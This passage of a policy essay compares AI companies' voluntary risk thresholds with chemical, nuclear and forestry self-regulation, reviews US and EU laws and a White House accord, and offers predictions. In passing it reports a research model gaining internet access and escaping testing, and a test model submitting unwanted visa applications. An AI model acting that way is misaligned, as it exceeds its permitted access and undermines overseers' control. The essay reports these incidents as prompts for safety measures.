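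That reason is credible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments. But it creates a lasting problem for this threshold, because as a company gets closer to automating its research, its methods become more valuable to others and it has good reason to hide more of the evidence. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of the company's, which is an improvement, but they cannot check the reasoning themselves.

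The terms of access have changed quickly. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report for a review published in October. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. By November METR had also seen extensive private data, but had to leave much of it out of what it published.

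Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to assess the risk. The company decides whether a model is highly capable, so an overconfident conclusion that a model falls below that threshold can remove the requirement for outsiders to check that conclusion. The trust can still request a review, and Anthropic invited METR without being required to.

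#### What crossing the threshold required

Anthropic's plans for models that cross this threshold are substantial:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers;
- records of all critical AI development work, which AI tools search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- systematic tests of the models' behaviour and tendencies;
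- a team or system that finds ways around its safeguards better than the participants in its public reward scheme do;
- risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews.

On 6 October, almost three months early, Anthropic reached its goal for testing its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Its automated system was compared with reward schemes that had run from April to September. Many of these plans would make an accident or a theft less likely, but none sets a level of risk at which the company has to stop. Anthropic would have a duty to delay only if it judged that one of the two competitive situations applied.

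Techkoll's Swedish report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic had made the threshold public, and the episode shows that a published threshold at least gives critics something definite to point to.

### The delays of autumn 2026

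On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wrote that the delay was to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up.

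These steps show that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety without a legal order, even eleven days after its shares began trading. They are weaker evidence that the threshold works. Anthropic's policy prescribes no fixed delay for a model that crosses the AI research threshold, so the company itself decided whether to delay and for how long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive argued for a slower pace but described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

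OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also began requiring one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

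The trigger was an incident, whereas the levels in OpenAI's framework describe what a model can do. A company can therefore act responsibly even if its thresholds had little influence on its decision. A model can also stay below every threshold and still escape its test environment because of a careless mistake in the setup. OpenAI's new procedures address this kind of failure, but the company itself decided when it was safe to resume.

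### Who has kept the commitments

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies published by companies among the 20 signatories, some after the deadline. All twelve describe how the company may update the policy, but only eight set out conditions for halting development. The eight include Anthropic's policy, seemingly as it stood before the 2026 rewrite.

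Chinese companies did worse. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that global compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy in 2025 and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. DeepSeek had not signed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed frameworks for five American developers but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai. Some may have published one since. Thresholds that covered only American companies would leave out the most capable open models, whose weights anyone can download.

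A published framework can also be weak. The 2025 assessment that found many of the twelve companies' commitments too vague to check also scored their frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve documents would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the weakness was a matter of choice. The elements most often missing included numerical limits on acceptable risk and capability levels at which development would pause, which are the parts most like a red line.

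These scores measure what companies wrote, but there is also evidence on whether they kept earlier promises. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading developers, and more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public behaviour. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

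The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so a zero did not necessarily mean that a company's security was poor. A firm may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. But outsiders could not tell a secretive company from a negligent one, so the commitment gave the public little assurance.

### What the laws and the accord enforce

GovAI notes that the frameworks began as voluntary documents and have become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The laws differ in whether a public authority can question the limit a company chooses.

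| Instrument | What it requires | Who can enforce it | Does it limit how dangerous a model may be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Publish a framework and follow it | The state attorney general | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | The state attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code set thresholds for them | The European Commission | Not by a fixed number, but the Commission can challenge the company's judgement |
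| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Nobody | No |

#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

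The law therefore requires a company to keep its promises but lets the company decide what to promise. California could sue a developer that ignored its published threshold, but a developer that first raised the threshold and explained why would have complied. Promising more also increases a company's legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer modest wording.

The leading companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic deals with laws such as SB 53 in compliance frameworks outside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for California's law and the European code. It applies the relevant parts of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI says also covers practices that go beyond the law. The thresholds the public debates may therefore be stricter than the text a court could enforce.

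New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a real limit, although a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign that December instead follows California's disclosure approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

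#### The European code

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale accidents and loss of control. The July 2025 code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. The text of the code that the Future of Life Institute compared with company frameworks requires signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", justify them and explain how they guide decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act.

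The company still proposes the threshold, as it does in California, but the duty to reduce the risk comes from the Act, so a company cannot escape it by rewriting its framework. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission could thus reject a threshold as too lax, though this power is new and its value will depend on whether the Commission has the expertise and the will to use it. The power also covers only models on the European market, so a dangerous model that a company uses solely in its American laboratories could fall largely outside it.

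#### The White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to monitor models during training and use, and to have an internal team check the controls. An independent board committee is to oversee that team and the outside auditor. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord morally binding.

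In December the companies agreed that each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

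An auditor under the accord would check whether a company's controls work. The audit could reveal a great deal, especially about the kind of mistakes that let OpenAI's research model reach the internet. But the auditor would not tell the company what level of danger is too high, and nobody has committed to publishing the results or acting on a bad one. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed at Seoul, have not signed the accord, and neither has any Chinese developer.

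Amodei has asked for more than any of these instruments provides. His outline for American legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and put evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. A legal speed limit would apply to Anthropic's American competitors too, which would answer the objection that led the company to drop its own promise to stop.

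## What the three records predict for AI thresholds without a treaty

Responsible Care, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) are evidence about AI only if AI shares the features that made them work or fail, which is the likeness premise of the substitution argument. The table compares the four industries on seven features and gives a reason for each judgement about AI.

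| Feature | Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Nuclear power (INPO) | Forests (FSC) | AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Moderate: accidents used to lower other firms' share prices | Strong: one accident could threaten every plant | Weak: one company's bad logging costs others little | Moderate, because a disaster would damage every developer's reputation but could also send customers to its rivals |
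| Measurable outcomes | Good: firms must report toxic releases and serious accidents | Good for shutdowns and radiation doses, poor for meltdowns | Good for tree cover, harder for wildlife | Poor, because testers can measure what a model can do but not how likely it is to cause a disaster |
| Inside inspection | None at first, later audits of procedures | About 20 people for two weeks, roughly every two years | Yearly audits that the owner pays for | Limited, because outside evaluators see only what companies choose to show them |
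| Penalties | No expulsions in the first decade | Probable loss of insurance | Loss of the certificate | Very weak, because a company that breaks its own threshold answers mainly to its own board |
| State backing | Strong: two federal agencies enforce accident rules | Very strong: a regulator can close the plant | Strong in Sweden, weak in Indonesia in the early 2000s | Uneven, because the European Commission can order a model off its market while the US government relies mostly on voluntary promises |
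| Buyer pressure | Weak on members, though members pressed their distributors | Weak: utilities mostly served their own regions | Strong in Europe and North America | Weak, because customers can judge how useful a model is but not whether its developer's limits are safe |
| Coverage | Most production, but many dangerous sites stay outside | Every operating plant | Little of the tropics | Partial, because several leading Chinese developers had no published thresholds in 2025 |

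AI most resembles nuclear power in that an accident at one company could damage the whole industry, a risk that made the utilities want a private regime. But AI has much weaker inspection, penalties and state backing, all of which helped the nuclear regime get results. The FSC needed less government help because foreign buyers asked for its label, and AI developers face no comparable demand.

AI thresholds most resemble Responsible Care before its audits began. Its members made general commitments, judged their own compliance and faced few consequences if they fell short. But American chemical plants had to obey federal accident rules, and no equivalent federal rules cover AI. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concluded that no institution could compel a leading developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. The European Commission has since gained that power,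 but only for models on the European market.

### Why AI might resemble nuclear power

The first argument for likeness is the small number of firms. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) expects that perhaps a dozen AI developers would need oversight, while the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's own regulator, oversees more than 3,000 firms.

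A small group can watch its members closely, and each member keeps more of the benefit of its own good behaviour. In the earlier example of ten paint plants, complying with the code did not pay, because each owner got back only a tenth of the $10 million that their compliance added to the industry's reputation. With three plants, an owner would spend $3 million and get back $3.3 million, so complying would pay even if the other two did nothing.

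Developers also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the risk of an AI disaster to the Three Mile Island accident. Such a disaster would be rare and catastrophic, attract heavy news coverage, and hurt every company in an industry that the public already views with pessimism. Developers already face bipartisan opposition to data centres in communities across the United States. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report Trump's claim that tech executives had agreed to ease this opposition by giving more money to local schools or helping to cut energy costs. Companies that can act together to ease local opposition might also act together on safety. But Responsible Care seems to have restored the chemical industry's reputation without measurably cutting emissions, so a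 shared reputation can also lead firms to spend on public relations.

Companies also hold most of the knowledge that an inspector would need. Thomas notes that much of it is secret or exists only in the heads of staff, and that government rules on pay and hiring make it hard to recruit those staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced models, had an operating budget of $15 million in July 2026. The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its part of the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

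Even in 2010, INPO's budget was more than six times CAISI's today. INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The utilities solved the shortage of expertise by lending their own engineers to inspect one another's plants.

This is a good argument for peer inspection, but AI companies' thresholds do not yet include it. By Thomas's count, every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that co-ordinates risk management among its members. The Forum has no legal authority over them, and AI developers have no regular equivalent of INPO's visits and grades.

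### Competition, small accidents and borders

American utilities competed little, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose its customers to another, but an AI developer may. Thomas describes a company that invests more in safety, releases its models later, loses customers and then risks losing the investors who pay for its next generation of computing power. In the example with three paint plants, the owner gained $0.3 million by complying alone. If the plant also lost $2 million in sales to rivals because it complied, the owner would lose $1.7 million. Having few firms helps much less when they take one another's customers.

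Stafford and colleagues model such a race in a study that Hatz reviews. They find that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Chemical companies also competed with one another, so Responsible Care, which has a weaker record than INPO, is the better guide on this point.

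Developers could limit the race by testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust action may deter them even where co-operation would clearly help. Antitrust law also limited how far the chemical association could punish its members.

The older regimes also learned from frequent small failures. The chemical plants in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study had more than 30 serious accidents a year, and every unplanned reactor shutdown gave INPO something to investigate and circulate. AI developers used to have little of this feedback, but small incidents have become more common. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force took its first action after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman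 cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told companies to report such behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Incident reports will help only if people can tell which incidents are warnings of something worse. Reactor engineers understand how a loss of cooling leads to a meltdown, so they know that a small leak matters. A model that files unwanted visa applications might have a fault that would be disastrous in a more capable system, or it might have misunderstood its test. Companies also need to use the same definition of an incident. Hatz reports that Ortega advises developers to decide in advance which events to report.

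Agreement on what to measure may come slowly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical trials and aviation as models, but acknowledges that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about drug trial endpoints or airworthiness standards. AI capabilities also change so quickly that what a pre-release audit should test keeps changing, whereas INPO had decades to learn how to inspect much the same kinds of reactor.

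AI models also cross borders more easily than reactors do. A reactor stays where it was built, and the government there can close it. A company can run a model in one country for users in another, and a thief can copy it. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The FSC's chain-of-custody certificates follow wood across borders, but wood can't be copied the way a model can.

Computer chips are easier to trace than software. In Hatz's review, Baker argues that inspectors could verify an AI agreement about as well as past nuclear agreements if they concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. But developers cannot inspect competitors' data centres abroad, so this kind of verification depends on governments. Hatz also describes Ding's research on American nuclear safety co-operation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex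 safety technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) gained that trust among power companies, but AI developers have more secrets to protect and more reason to suspect one another.

### What writers on AI propose

Most writers who apply these precedents to AI want a public authority behind the private one. Simpson and colleagues used regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories to draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They wanted to show how bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum could use companies' expertise without overburdening them. Both industries had strong regulators throughout, so the lessons apply to private initiatives that supplement regulation and don't show how well those initiatives would work alone.

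The studies of domestic safety rules that Hatz reviewed are fairly optimistic, but several call for an outside body with a clear mandate to audit companies or respond to incidents. Wasil and colleagues propose requiring developers to prove that their risks are below limits set in advance. A company's threshold also sets a limit in advance, but the company itself judges the proof.

An early paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), predicted that self-regulation alone would not be enough but could help build the infrastructure for formal rules. The second point has held up well, since California, New York and the European Union all built their rules on company frameworks.

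#### A supervised industry regulator

The most detailed proposal comes from Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, who wants Congress to give the AI industry a body like FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. Congress would create an agency like the SEC for AI and require every developer above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. Members' fees would fund the work, so the Forum could pay staff market wages.

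Major rules would need public comment and the agency's approval within months. Smaller changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, and the agency could reverse them for a limited time.

Thomas gives the example of a model that exceeds a set score on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to send the Forum further test results before release. If these were inadequate, it would have to improve its safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model without finishing the process, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency might sue if the Forum did nothing. This keeps the structure of a company threshold but takes the final decision away from the company.

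The proposal addresses two problems that the older regimes faced. Compulsory membership would prevent free riding among the developers it covered, and a statute would protect their co-operation from antitrust law. In return, the government would have to approve the rules and keep the power to override the Forum. Because the government would be delegating authority to the Forum, the proposal does not support the idea that private rules can replace state rules.

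A board with a seat for every company could become too lenient. Thomas accepts that a dozen powerful members would need strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. FINRA failed to stop Bernie Madoff's fraud, although Thomas argues that misconduct would be harder to hide among a dozen developers than among thousands of brokers.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July 2026. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit their models for tests up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. Nuclear training also went from voluntary to mandatory when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned INPO's method into a binding rule, but that took a lawsuit and more than ten years.

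Nguyen and colleagues worry that AI companies would pay for their own evaluation, as issuers of securities paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose using only money from outside the industry to write the safety standards, letting the companies pay for shared testing tools, and tying the companies' funding to guaranteed access, including to models the companies use only internally. Forest owners also pay their auditors, but those auditors have still withdrawn some certificates, so payment does not always corrupt an audit.

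They also recommend continuous monitoring and certifying a company's processes, because test results go out of date as models change. But outside audits of Responsible Care members' management systems had no discernible effect on emissions. Continuous monitoring might avoid this problem if it recorded what models did, as well as whether a company had a procedure for watching them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes a framework in which federal examiners would test models and inspect developers from the beginning, and only the government would impose binding consequences. Accredited private verifiers might help later. The framework would avoid a board made up of the companies it regulates, but the government would have to hire experts it now lacks.

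Both designs are national, so an American regulator could set conditions for foreign companies that sold models in the United States, but not for a laboratory that served only customers elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues also expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Even if Congress adopted one of these plans, the plan would do only part of what a treaty would do.

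#### Insurance as the enforcer

The AI industry could also copy the link between INPO and the utilities' insurer, but Thomas doubts that insurers could do the same for catastrophic AI risks. The pool of private nuclear insurers provides policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner, and the government provides another layer above that. Developers may also discount the cost of a catastrophe because they expect it to bankrupt them anyway.

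*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is more hopeful about the nuclear model and says INPO got a plant owner's top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. This may refer to Peach Bottom, but there the company itself sent INPO's critical letter to the NRC, which had already closed the plant. An AI regime designed on the belief that INPO could remove executives by itself would rely too much on peer pressure.

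### How much protection partial coverage gives

An invented example shows why coverage matters so much when a single failure could be a catastrophe. Suppose eight developers each have a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic breach over some period, and their failures are independent. The chance that all eight avoid one is 0.9 to the power of eight, or 0.43, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 57 per cent. The table shows what happens when thresholds reduce the risk at some or all of the developers.

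| Risk at each developer | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent at all eight | 57.0 per cent |
| 3 per cent at six, 10 per cent at two | 32.5 per cent |
| 3 per cent at all eight | 21.6 per cent |
| 5 per cent at all eight | 33.7 per cent |
| 3 per cent at six, 15 per cent at two | 39.8 per cent |

Thresholds that cover six of the eight companies still reduce the risk a lot. But the two companies outside the scheme now have a 19 per cent combined chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 17 per cent for the six members. Further improvements by the members would help less and less, because most of the remaining risk would come from the two outsiders.

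A weaker rule that covered all eight and reduced the risk only to 5 per cent would do almost as well as the stricter rule for six. Indonesia similarly required less of each timber company but reached far more of them. A treaty with modest terms could therefore match much stricter company policies if governments enforced it everywhere.

The last row allows for customers and investors moving to the outsiders while the members take more care. If this shift raised each outsider's risk to 15 per cent, it would cancel nearly a third of the benefit. Each outsider's risk would have to reach about 28 per cent to cancel all of it, so a scheme could be worth having even if it pushed some business towards careless companies.

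The failures might not be independent, because if every developer relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to fail together. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be lower than in the table, but thresholds based on that test would also do less to reduce it.

### Five predictions

These predictions assume that no treaty on red lines is in force by the end of 2029 and that developers keep publishing thresholds. The percentages are rough judgements because nobody can calculate them from three industries.

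**Procedures will improve more than outcomes (about 80 per cent likely).** Developers will have better documents, more auditors and more active boards, but researchers will find no clear evidence that these caused fewer serious incidents. The precedent is Responsible Care's outside audits. AI companies are already starting this way. The deadlines that Stan lists for signatories of the White House accord all concern teams, auditors, plans, standards and meetings. The prediction would be weakened if serious incidents fell faster at companies with strict thresholds than at similar companies without them. Researchers would need to allow for self-selection, because careful companies may be the ones that join. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies that scored highest on their 2023 promises tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier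 Model Forum.

**Developers will do more to prevent harms to themselves than harms to other people (about 70 per cent).** Accidents cost chemical companies money, and those in Responsible Care probably had fewer of them, but they did not cut pollution faster than other companies. Developers have similar reasons to prevent theft of model weights and to stop models from escaping tests and embarrassing the company. They have less reason to give up a profitable model because criminals might misuse it. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord, so companies sometimes give up short-term revenue. A stronger counterexample would be a developer that held back a profitable model for a year or more, mainly to protect outsiders and without any legal order.

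**Some developers near the frontier will stay outside any common scheme (about 90 per cent).** The precedents are the FSC's small share of tropical forest and the reactor start-ups that have not joined INPO. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Chinese developers have even less reason to accept an American scheme. INPO is the exception among utilities because one that left would probably lose its insurance. A common AI scheme might keep its members in the same way if suppliers of chips or computing power refused to serve developers without outside checks. The prediction would be wrong if every developer within a year of the frontier, including those in China, had published thresholds and accepted outside checks by the end of 2029.

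**Companies will loosen thresholds as their models approach them if outsiders cannot object (about 65 per cent likely).** Short and Toffel found that firms kept their promises better when regulators watched them closely, but the chemical association and WANO both tightened their rules when their reputations were at stake. Because this evidence is mixed, the prediction also rests on AI developers' behaviour, such as Anthropic's decision to narrow a security standard eight days before first applying it. A public accident would probably lead companies to tighten their rules for a time. If a developer kept a threshold unchanged for a year even though a competitor overtook it as a result, that would be evidence against the prediction.

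**American officials will cite companies' own controls as a reason for less federal oversight (about 70 per cent likely).** The NRC cut its inspections in 2026 while its chairman praised the industry's safety culture. The workplace safety regulator planned fewer inspections of Responsible Care firms. On the day Trump signed the White House accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised that the government would not limit AI development. OpenAI has proposed a national law that would build on existing state laws and then bar states from making their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

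There is also evidence against this last prediction. The accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. The prediction would fail if Congress gave federal examiners power to inspect developers, or if CAISI's budget rose to near the $84 million it reportedly needs. The prediction is also much less likely to hold in Europe, where the Commission has just gained new powers.

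### The regimes that did not last

All three older regimes have lasted for more than 30 years, which is one reason researchers have so much evidence about them. Private regimes that collapsed early left fewer records. Suppose 20 industries wrote safety codes, five of the codes lasted, and three of those five worked. A researcher who looked only at the codes that lasted would find a success rate of 60 per cent, but the rate for all 20 would be 15 per cent if none of the failed codes had worked. Some of the five predictions may therefore be too optimistic about AI thresholds.

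The bias can also run the other way, because historians might credit public regulation for a private code that worked so well that a legislature quickly made it law. Other private bodies have mixed records. In finance, Thomas describes both the 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal, which led the SEC to require more public representatives on governing boards, and nearly a century of industry bodies writing and enforcing rules under public supervision.

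The three cases are not fully independent. They developed between 1979 and 1993, mostly under the same American and European governments, and may have succeeded or failed for reasons that no longer apply. Hatz reports similar warnings from historians of nuclear policy, who have only one history to study and cannot test what would have happened without a particular decision.

Timing makes comparison with AI especially difficult. Responsible Care took 17 years from its American launch to require outside audits, and WANO took 22 years to vote for mandatory reviews. Anthropic published the first AI threshold policy in September 2023, and within three years outside evaluators were reviewing its risk reports. By this measure AI companies are moving much faster than the older industries did, but the technology they are trying to control is also changing much faster. Hatz suggests that the most relevant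 nuclear comparison may change before researchers have finished studying the previous one.
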